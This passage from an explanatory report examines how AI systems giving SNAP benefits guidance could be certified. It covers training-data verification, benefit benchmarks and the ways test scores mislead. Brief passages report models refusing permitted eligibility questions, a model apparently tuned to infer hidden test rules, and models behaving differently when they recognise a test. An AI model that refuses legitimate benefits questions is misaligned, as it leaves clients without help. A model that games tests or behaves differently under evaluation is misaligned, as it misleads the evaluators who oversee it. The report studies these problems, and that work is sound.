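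*LLM Dataset Inference* proposes combining weak signals from many documents to test a whole dataset, instead of testing single documents. This approach is better suited to a claim about an entire official record. But a positive result would show only that the model had trained on some of the record, while the developer claimed that it had trained on all of it.

### Searching the training text

When a developer publishes its training data, a certifier can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's outputs back to trillions of training tokens. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its models' training data. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training text, then ranks the documents containing them by how closely their wording matches. To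 find these passages, it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so finding a phrase among a trillion tokens takes only about 40 comparisons.

For SNAP, searchable training data would be more informative than anything a closed model allows. If a model stated the old Alaska limit, an official could check whether the same sentence appeared in a 2024 manual. The official could also search for every state's manual and list the missing ones.

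Exact matching is unreliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name cut the matching passage short. An answer that put the Idaho rule into plain English would probably cause the same problem. An exact match shows that the sentence was in the data, but it doesn't show that a particular document caused the answer, since hundreds of pages may contain the same words. The certifier also has to trust that the published data is the data the developer used.

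### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to remove that last assumption. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, they propose a five-step procedure that a developer can use to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model.

1. The developer commits to the data. It runs every document through a hash function, which converts text into a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprints into a single number. That number determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different start and order.
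2. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of its parameters, known as a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the number from step 1, confirms that it produces the reported starting parameters, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
4. The verifier examines every segment between checkpoints with cheap statistical tests and marks the suspicious ones.
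5. The verifier re-runs the training for the suspicious segments and for some random ones. The results never match exactly, because hardware introduces small variations, so the verifier accepts any that are close enough.

The commitment in step 1 prevents a developer from inventing a training history for a finished model. Without a fixed order, a dishonest developer could craft documents, or arrange real ones, so that training appeared to lead to the model it already had.

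Step 4 relies on the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where loss is a measure of prediction error. This figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fade. The verifier tests 1% of the documents in each segment to see whether the jump comes in the right place. It also checks how far the parameters moved. In one simulated fraud, the researchers joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which could have included secret data. The parameters leapt at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the documents that supposedly came before it.

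The tests take about 1.3% of the computing power used in training. The verifier makes four sets of predictions, each on 1% of the data, and a prediction takes about a third as much computing power as a training step on the same text (4 × 0.01 × ⅓). The main experiment had 18 segments, so re-running one would add about 5.6%.

The test most relevant to a SNAP developer detects overclaiming, in which a developer lists documents that it never used. The verifier finds the level of memorisation change below which, say, the lowest 10% of held-out documents fall. Few documents that the model really trained on should fall below it. If the developer secretly skipped half of the claimed documents, at least about 5% of them should. The verifier then calculates

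λ = share of claimed documents below the level ÷ share of held-out documents below the level,

which gives an approximate upper limit on the fraction skipped, in this case 0.5 or more. When the researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, λ consistently separated the altered segments from the honest ones. A high value is a reason to re-run the segment, not proof of fraud.

But an official record would be far smaller than 5% of a segment. If all SNAP manuals came to 50 million tokens in a training set of 10 trillion, they would make up 0.0005% of the data, and testing a random 1% sample would hardly show that they were missing. The verifier could do better by using the committed order to find the segments where the manuals should appear, then testing the manuals themselves. Results for single documents are noisy, so this should work better for the whole set of manuals than for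 one page.

The procedure has other gaps. Choi and colleagues describe it as an opening proposal without mathematical guarantees, and they tested it on models with at most 1 billion parameters. It can miss a modest amount of data secretly added in a few segments. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, because that data does not exist when the developer makes its commitment. It also cannot verify the training data of a model whose developer did not fix the starting parameters and data order in this way before training.

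Confidentiality may be the largest practical obstacle, since the verifier needs the data, the code and the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to hand over checkpoints. Encrypting them does not solve the problem, because the verifier has to decrypt them to run the checks.

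### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic proof could avoid this exposure. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data and the model, along with a mathematical proof that training on that data produced that model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the model. Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic methods impractically slow in 2023. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a much faster system, but it still took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. Choi and colleagues' main experiment used 18,000 steps to train a language model 12 times larger. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving those steps would take about six months.

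Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can isolate a computation even from the machine's owner, then sign a record of which program ran, on which data and with what result. *Laminator* (Duddu et al., 2024) uses such processors to produce signed statements about a model's training data and performance. The developer keeps its secrets and nobody has to repeat the training, but the certifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that no one has extracted the signing key. Like the procedure with checkpoints, this works only if the developer sets it up before training starts.

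### What a perfect proof would leave open

A perfect proof would link a model to a set of files, but the agencies that issue the manuals would still need to confirm that the files were the official record. They could publish a fingerprint of each edition for a certifier to compare with the developer's list. The fingerprints could also be used to check that a benefits assistant looks up the current Idaho manual, which takes one comparison and requires no access to the model's training.

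The proof also would not show whether the model could recall the rules and apply them correctly. Someone has to test that by giving it a family's case and checking the answer.

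## What do tests on government tasks measure, and what have they found?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the work of building one is deciding what a good answer would contain, for example when the question is about a family's benefits. The meaning of every score depends on that decision.

### How Propel built its SNAP test

Dave Guarino, who wrote Propel's series and knows SNAP's rules well, began by putting questions to several models side by side, without a formal test, and noting what was good, mediocre or bad in the answers. Some questions had one correct answer, such as the income limit for a household of two. Others were about problems that clients run into, such as a monthly deposit that never arrived. Propel recommends starting this way because it is faster than writing code and shows which topics need closer testing.

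Propel next tested the models on plain facts. A model that has the wrong income limit can't work out whether an agency was right to turn a family down, so factual errors cause errors on harder tasks. In February 2025, most models gave the previous fiscal year's limits. Propel counted this as a fault when comparing models, but considered it easy to fix in its own product, since the software could supply the current limits along with the question.

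Propel also wrote questions on state differences, practical steps and plain language, because guidance takes more than facts. In one pair of questions, which differ only by state, a person who lost a job two months ago has no income and $10,000 in the bank. The model may reply only with "yes", "no" or "refuse", and the expected answer is no in Texas and yes in California. A model that discouraged everyone would pass only the Texas question. OpenAI's models all failed the California question, either by answering wrongly or by refusing, while Anthropic's and Google's passed.

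A question about when to report income from a new job was harder. The right choice was "it depends", but two OpenAI models chose "immediately" and Anthropic's chose "after the first paycheck". When Propel added details about a client in California, the right choice became "not until your next report", and only one model chose it.

A program can easily mark multiple-choice replies or search an answer for "$292". A second model marks style. In one test, it failed an answer explaining what to do about a letter demanding $3,000 in overpaid benefits, because words such as "procedures" and "correspondence" might be too hard for someone reading at a sixth-grade level. Multiple-choice replies do not show why a model failed, so Propel often repeats failed questions without the fixed choices and has a person read the full answer.

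Propel scores usefulness and harm separately from accuracy. The harmful answers it looks for include those that tell eligible people they are ineligible. A refusal to answer doesn't misstate any rules, but it doesn't help either, and how much it should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test. Propel may tolerate a refusal in a general comparison if a wrong answer could do serious damage, but it might penalise the same refusal heavily when testing its own assistant, because the client may then have to phone the agency.

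Seven models scored between 48% and 80% on the first 25 questions. Each question was worth four percentage points, so a model that scored 80% got one more answer right than a model that scored 76%. Propel published the questions for others to extend. In April 2025, Willison used them to try out the testing software in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (2025).

### Public Benefits Bench

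Vals AI applied a similar approach on a larger scale in *Public Benefits Bench*, first published on June 9, 2026. Its 459 questions cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. The questions are scenarios modelled on common problems of SNAP clients, not a random sample of real enquiries, and specialists in SNAP policy checked them. Each scenario pairs an opening question with background facts. In one, the client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana and reveals the size of the bonus later in the conversation.

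The specialists also validated 2,931 criteria for good answers, on average between six and seven per question. A system's score is the share of criteria that its answers meet. Vals AI publishes scores on 230 of the questions, which it picked at random.

GPT-5.5 plays the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 marks the conversation against the criteria. In an example that Vals AI reproduces, the client has lost eligibility in Missouri and wants to know how long the money left on the benefit card will last. According to the background facts, Missouri removes unused benefits 274 days after issuing them, even if the client still uses the card. The tested system could not find this rule and explained that Missouri keeps its policy memos behind a password. It described the two methods that federal rules allow and told the client to plan for the stricter one, which happened to be Missouri's. The answers met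 three of the five criteria, but the resulting score of 60% does not show that a client who followed the advice would have lost no money.

The score counts the criteria that answers meet, but Vals AI summarised the first version as if it counted correct answers. It wrote that the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered correctly only 71.7% of the time, so clients would get wrong answers in nearly 30% of cases. An answer can miss a criterion by leaving out a warning, without containing anything false. An answer that meets six criteria out of seven can still do harm if the seventh was the one that mattered.

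The marking also introduces error. Vals AI compared Claude Opus 4.7's marks with those of SNAP specialists on 124 criteria from 20 answers, and the two agreed on 80.6%. When they disagreed, Claude was usually stricter. It failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the specialists passed, and passed seven that they failed. If Claude marked better answers just as strictly, a faultless system would score about 82%. The sample is small and all the answers came from one model, but the best scores may be closer to the practical maximum than they look.

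#### Tools and knowledge

Vals AI tested the models in four conditions, with and without web search and with and without a conversation. It has since published version 1.1 of the study, with new figures. The table gives the average scores of the 12 models that appear in both versions.

| Condition | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single question, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Single question with search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
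| Conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In the first version, search and conversation helped about equally. In version 1.1, conversation alone added 24.5 percentage points and search alone added 4.5. Vals AI's account of version 1.1 does not explain the difference. The models and the number of questions are the same, so the difference probably comes from how Vals AI ran or marked the test. Both versions support the conclusion that a SNAP assistant should be able to ask questions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

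Vals AI's best-known finding is that how models use tools matters more than what they already know. Its main example is GLM 5.1, which scored 26.0% without help in version 1.1 and 61.8% with both search and conversation, about six points behind the study's leader. More searching did not mean better answers. Kimi K2.6 made about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 19 and scored 68.1%. Search without conversation lowered the scores of two models.

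Claude Fable 5 is a counterexample in the first version. It scored 63.4% with neither search nor conversation, more than any other model scored with both. Across the 13 models in that version, the correlation between scores with neither aid and scores with both was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 12 models in version 1.1, it is 0.56. A model's performance without the aids therefore predicted a good deal of its performance with them, so Vals AI states the finding too strongly. The results still support testing complete systems instead of models alone.

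#### Archived as saturated

Vals AI no longer runs the first version on new models because, according to its notice, performance "has saturated". The results don't fit the usual meaning of saturation, which is that the best systems score too high for a benchmark to separate them. Scores ranged from 44.3% to 71.7%, the leader was almost ten points ahead of the next model, and Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model could be trusted with SNAP guidance. Vals AI probably replaced the first version with version 1.1 and used its standard wording for retired tests.

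On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 1.1 with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9% and Wonder Full with 73.8%. The lowest of the 50 models scored 41.4%, so the test still distinguishes well between systems. Newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 56.6%, about ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Where the systems failed

The specialists found that models struggled most when an answer depended on local office procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview, because agencies often do not publish them. Models also struggled with recent changes to immigrants' eligibility and with questions that combined several rules. Vals AI therefore advises agencies to build narrow assistants that draw on their internal manuals.

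The scores by topic are less reliable because some topics have very few questions. Vals AI reports that scores in version 1.1 range from 41.2% on denials (three questions) to 86.1% on certification periods (two questions), and concludes that a question's topic predicts its difficulty well. Among the four topics with at least 20 questions, scores range only from 54.8% to 60.3%.

The test also can't be used to certify a system for a single state, because its 230 questions come from 42 states, with a disproportionate share from California and New York. A state like Idaho may have only a handful. Vals AI has not yet rated the questions by what is at stake. The results also don't include a score for human caseworkers, which would help an agency judge whether 77% is better or worse than what clients get now.

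### Tests in other countries

Researchers elsewhere have tested models on other kinds of government work. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used recent Chinese and English policy documents. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of office work for German administration with checks on matters such as energy use. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes the City of Amsterdam's test suite, which began with the city's own staff.

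| Source | Language | What the test covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chinese and English | Explaining clauses, proposing solutions, judging compliance | DeepSeek-R1 led 11 models with 77%; compliance was hardest on average |
| Dalerci and colleagues | German | Summaries, answers from a supplied text, topic extraction; also false content, energy, openness and political values | A different model led each of the three tasks, out of 39 |
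| Samson and colleagues | Dutch | Factual accuracy, honesty, bias, energy, cost and openness about training data | None of more than 30 models was best at everything; better answers cost more money and energy |

The three tests measure different abilities. In the German question-answering task, the model answers from a text it is given, so a high score is evidence of careful reading, not of knowing German benefit law. The Dutch suite's measure of factual accuracy draws on MMLU and ARC, two general collections of exam questions originally written in English, so a model could do well on it without knowing anything about Amsterdam's services.

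Model rankings on POLIS-Bench depend on the scoring rule. Yang and colleagues scored each answer twice, by how closely its wording resembled a reference answer and by whether another model judged it correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest for resemblance (0.71) but lowest for correctness (40%), so it could repeat the language of a policy without answering the question.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 2,500 of their questions and tested it on the remaining 558. Its accuracy rose from a little over 50% to about 95%, above every general model they tested, while its score on a hard science exam stayed at 37%. They used a model to write several questions for each policy, then split the questions at random, so questions about the same policy could appear in both the training and test sets. Bao and colleagues prevented this in PolicyBench. The small model may have learned a lot about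 these policies and this style of question, but the result is weak evidence that it could handle a new policy.

Dalerci and colleagues examined their own test unusually closely. They found that 15 other models were statistically indistinguishable from the top one in question answering. They also had three models mark the same answers, and the models' agreement reached the conventional threshold on only one of five measures. An office choosing a model could still treat the top 16 as tied and compare their energy use, which varied by a factor of 63 across all 39 models.

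Amsterdam had difficulty deciding what to measure. The city's advisory board put inclusion and factual accuracy first, while 429 users of its staff chatbot cared most about quality and accuracy and much less about inclusion. The board also accepted a failure to answer if the response was honest about the model's limits, whereas Propel's client assistant would lose marks for not answering. Both standards are reasonable, because a civil servant can look elsewhere more easily than an applicant can. A certificate would therefore have to specify which users' needs the test represents.

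### From a score to a claim about competence

These scores are evidence of competence only if the tasks and the marking represent the work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how well benchmark makers justify treating scores as evidence of competence, which is the problem of construct validity. They selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, all from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences. A team of 29 specialists examined each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these.

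About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27%, at least some questions came from whatever material was easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

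These figures partly reflect how researchers write papers, since a paper can argue well for a poor test or offer no argument for a valid one. The review also excluded tests that companies publish without peer review, so it did not assess Public Benefits Bench. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, a certifier needs the missing arguments for validity, because without them an outsider cannot tell what a high score is evidence of.

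The first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to define the ability being tested and measure its parts separately. For SNAP, that would mean a separate score for each of the five abilities, from knowing the rules to referring cases. Public Benefits Bench divides its results by topic and by stage of the process, not by ability, so a system that scores 77% might be excellent at recall and poor at knowing when to send someone to a lawyer.

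A test should also avoid measuring other skills by accident. Suppose a model correctly calculates a family's benefit as $688 but enters it in the wrong field of a form. A program that checks only the correct field would record an arithmetic error. Testers can avoid this by testing separately whether the model follows the required format, or by allowing it another attempt.

Test makers should also draw questions that represent the whole range of the work. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that uses convenient numbers because people were expected to sit it without calculators. Success on it would not predict success with awkward numbers. The same could happen with SNAP questions copied from training materials, where a household might have exactly $400 of net income, while real households often have irregular wages and childcare bills that change every month. Bean and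 colleagues also recommend rewording questions, since small changes in phrasing can alter a model's answer.

Anyone who reuses an older exam or dataset should explain its limits and compare results on the old and new versions. Test makers should also prepare for test questions leaking into training data (contamination), report uncertainty, and then study the errors. A system that fails a household question because it misunderstands who customarily shares meals has a gap in its SNAP expertise, but if it fails only because its answer lacked a phrase the marking model was looking for, the test needs repair. The last recommendation is to set out the whole argument, from the definition to the final claim.

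### What public administration adds

A test that validly measures how well an AI system answers questions may still be a poor guide to how well it does government work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) derived criteria for benchmarks from established theories of bureaucracy, automation and digital government. They used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) and found that no benchmark met all the criteria.

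The first criterion is that a benchmark should follow a process of connected tasks. In Maria's case, the system would decide whether Jordan belongs to her household, request the missing documents, calculate the benefit and write the notice. An error about Jordan would affect every later step. Public Benefits Bench includes questions from every stage of the process, but each scenario is independent of the others.

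Each task should also be realistic, and so should the mix of tasks. A realistic version of the $10,000 question would include bank statements and a half-completed form, and would give the system a caseworker's tools. Public servants spend most of their time on routine administration, so a test made entirely of difficult judgements would misrepresent the job. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the Dutch benefits scandal and to MIDAS, an automated system in Michigan, where reviews criticised too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

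Another criterion is that the tasks come from the public sector or are subject to the same requirements. A shop's chatbot can refuse a refund without justifying the decision, but a SNAP agency has to justify a denial from its records, and a hearing officer may overturn it, as in the Alaska case. A test that met this criterion would grade the reasons and documentation as well as the result.

The remaining criteria are whether test makers report cost and fairness. Vals AI reports cost. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 per question, while MiMo V2.6 Pro cost 8 cents and scored 68.9%, eight points lower. An agency might accept the lower score for general information but not for advice on appeals. To measure fairness, a tester could ask the same SNAP questions in English and Spanish, or compare results for citizens and immigrants. Depending on the use, the standard might be equal performance or a minimum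 level for every group. Public Benefits Bench has no such comparison, so its average could hide much worse service for some applicants.

About 78% of the papers reported neither cost nor fairness. Only 1.9% reported fairness, and a single paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks covered both a connected process and work specific to the public sector. These were in areas such as court administration, logistics and security, and none concerned benefits.

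The language model's labels varied in reliability. Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 54 papers by hand and found poor agreement with the model on which benchmarks followed a process. The model labelled 27% of them that way, compared with 9% for the human readers. It also identified fewer public-sector benchmarks than the readers did, so the count of eight is rough. The main conclusion is more reliable because it depends mostly on the scarcity of results for cost and fairness, where the model's labels matched the readers' well.

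The criteria are too strict to use as a pass mark, because every benchmark fails and an agency would learn nothing about which one to prefer. Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately ignored whether a benchmark that met every criterion would be feasible. They propose a less strict use, in which each criterion a test meets makes it more informative and each gap limits what a buyer may conclude. The evidence also does not have to come from one test. A state could take its accuracy figures from Public Benefits Bench, get prices from the supplier and run its own comparison in Spanish.

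The criteria are not strict enough in one respect, because none of them requires the answer key to be correct and current. A benchmark could cover a full application from interview to notice, report cost and fairness, and still mark a system wrong for correctly answering that Alaska has dropped its asset limit. For SNAP, a certifier would need to require at least that a specialist has also checked every expected answer against the rules in force on the day of the test.

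## When does a high test score mislead?

Even a realistic test with a current answer key can overstate a system's competence. The model may have trained on the questions, or the developer may have reported only its best result. An accurate average score can also hide the errors that matter most. Many of the best-documented examples come from tests of computer programming, but the same problems can occur in a test of SNAP guidance.

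### Contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways test questions and answers get into training data. Software that copies web pages can pick up the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions. Developers may also refine a model on examples that resemble test items, or deliberately add the items themselves to raise its score. Propel's SNAP questions are public, so they could enter training data without anyone intending it.

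Learning the subject of a test is not contamination. A model that learned Idaho's $5,000 limit from the state manual can use it for any Idaho household, while one that learned only the expected answer to a test question about one Idaho family may be wrong about a different family, whose savings are in a pension.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task describes a fault in a public software project, and hidden tests check the model's repair. The original human repairs are also public, and many developers train models on those projects. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and recommended that other developers stop too.

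OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task and try to draw out details they should not have known. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. The model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced the setting.

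This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the answers. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores, which a certifier would need to know.

### Detecting contamination and measuring its effect

One way to detect contamination is to see whether a model can recite the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tried this with four base models, which developers have not yet refined into chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

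The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems it recited | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
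| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the adjusted score does not estimate its true ability. It counts some questions as failures even though the model could have answered them without having seen them, and it misses any leaked questions that the model did not recite.

To measure the effect of exposure to test answers properly, a researcher has to control that exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue in the question to the right one. For each of two open models, Singh trained two copies, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, then tested both copies on all the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level of guessing.

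The experiment also showed a weakness in a common check for contamination, which is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the advantage stayed almost the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing the tasks' structure reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6. A tester who reworded SNAP questions and saw no drop in the scores could wrongly conclude that the model had not seen them. The effects may differ in size on ordinary tests, since Singh's training repeated each answer 64 times and the models had no other way to find it.

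New questions of the same kind are a better check, because a memorised answer no longer fits. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. But the scores may have fallen because the altered tasks are harder. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation because, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test's makers wrote the original tasks from scratch to limit contamination. To check whether the altered tasks are harder, a tester could give both versions to people, or to a model trained before the originals appeared.

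The safest test questions concern events after the model's training cutoff. A model whose training ended in June 2026 cannot have memorised the answer to a question about SNAP's October 2026 limits. But it could fail that question because the new limits were not in its training data, so a low score would not prove that earlier high scores came from memorised answers. The tester can distinguish between these explanations by giving the model the new limits and asking it to apply them to a household that appears in no earlier test.

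Test makers can also make contamination less likely. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique strings that mark a file as test material so that developers can filter it out of training data. But filtering by canary string misses a blog post that copies the questions without the string.

### Wrong answer keys

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified also rejected correct answers. Experienced engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that it didn't include.

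That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole test. A system that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement. A model that had memorised the original repair could still pass a flawed task because it would know the required function name, so wrong answer keys increase the advantage a model gets from contamination.

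An answer key can also accept wrong answers, and an audit of failed tasks cannot find this error. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for it by writing plausible but incorrect repairs that passed the existing tests, then adding tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs. The scores of the five leading systems fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and the leader dropped to fifth place.

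Replacing the test did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% were broken, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete repair.

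For a SNAP test, specialists should answer the questions themselves before they see the answer key, then check samples of both the AI system's passed and failed answers. If they check only the failures, they will miss an answer that gets full marks for citing the right rule but wrongly tells the family not to apply.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

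R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ (standard error of the difference)

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected random error. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Tests with more questions were generally less saturated, because smaller differences can be detected with a larger sample.

Saturation is clearly common, but the figure of 29, or nearly half, is not a firm estimate because it depends heavily on how the researchers calculated random error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculated it as if a test of n questions had only √n. For a 400-question test with top scores of 92% and 90%, calculating the error as if there were 20 questions gives a saturation of 0.95, which is very high, while counting all 400 gives 0.38, which is moderate. When the researchers counted every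 question as a check, more than 80% of the benchmarks moved into a different category, although their ranking stayed much the same.

Saturation matters less to a certifier than to someone choosing the best model. If the test is valid and five SNAP assistants all score 98%, all five may deserve a certificate. The certifier still has to find out whether the 2% of wrong answers come from flawed questions or from a type of household that every system gets wrong.

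### Choosing the best result and tuning to the test

Random variation can inflate a reported score if the developer chooses which result to report. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a SNAP assistant, each of which would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of each version's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. If the versions' results varied independently, the highest of the ten scores would average about 93.3%, though the version that earned it would be no better than the others.

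*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites research on chatbot arenas, websites that rank models by users' votes. The research found that OpenAI, Meta and Google had been able to test multiple variants in ways that gamed the rankings. Developers also select for high scores without meaning to mislead. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training models, explains that developers use benchmark numbers to choose their data, their settings and the version they release. A certifier can prevent the problem by having the developer name one version in advance, then testing it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

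Developers can also tune a model to a known test without training it on the test's questions, by having it practise on similar ones or match the style the marker prefers. Such gains may not carry over to other tests. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study in which improving a model on one programming benchmark helped little on others.

Tuning can be hard to distinguish from contamination. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a choral writing task, it listed four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked but the instructions did not contain. While solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate. More generally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so its score may be a poor guide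 to its ordinary behaviour.

### General ability or knowledge of the field

A system may score 85% on a SNAP test because it has learned the program's rules well, or because it is a strong general reasoner that reads carefully, calculates correctly and guesses sensibly when it hasn't learned a rule.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, investigated what a large set of scores had in common. The method, factor analysis, comes from psychology. It assumes that a few hidden abilities, or factors, cause scores on different tasks to rise and fall together:

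score on a task = (weight × ability), added up over all abilities, + error

Kearns applied it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following a chain of logic. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was the strongest influence on 15 of them. A model's size predicted 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" which earlier researchers had found in such scores is best explained as a stand-in for size. The proposed alternative makes each ability depend partly on size:

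ability = (weight × log of model size) + remainder

In that version, three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the change to the inclusion of size, but the thesis's own results suggest that it came from rescaling the scores, which the alternative also did to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near the top. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The alternative also predicted scores on new tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the difference could be due to chance.

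There is good evidence that a high score on one test partly reflects something general. Scores on quite different tasks rise together, with an average correlation of 0.64, or 0.48 after allowing for model size. Kearns used abstract multiple-choice puzzles, so how much a score reflects something general could be different for questions about benefits.

A system can't work out arbitrary rules, such as Idaho's asset limit, from general ability, so a test that rewards sensible guesses will overstate how well it applies them. Testers can include questions whose correct answer differs from the sensible guess. They can also run the system without its SNAP documents. If the score barely changes, either the model had already learned the rules or the test did not require them. Questions about recent rule changes would help show which.

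### How many cases a certifier needs

A certifier wants to know how a system will do on cases outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (accuracy on the questions in the test) from "generalized accuracy" (accuracy on all questions of that kind). Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different set of questions could have given a different score. NIST found pairs of models that clearly differed in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

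Suppose a SNAP assistant answers 190 of 200 randomly chosen questions correctly. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its generalized accuracy:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct (0.95), n is the number of questions (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is 91.0% to 97.3%. If a certificate required 95%, the assistant would have reached that score on the test without showing that it meets the standard in general. It would need at least 197 correct answers to put the whole range above 95%.

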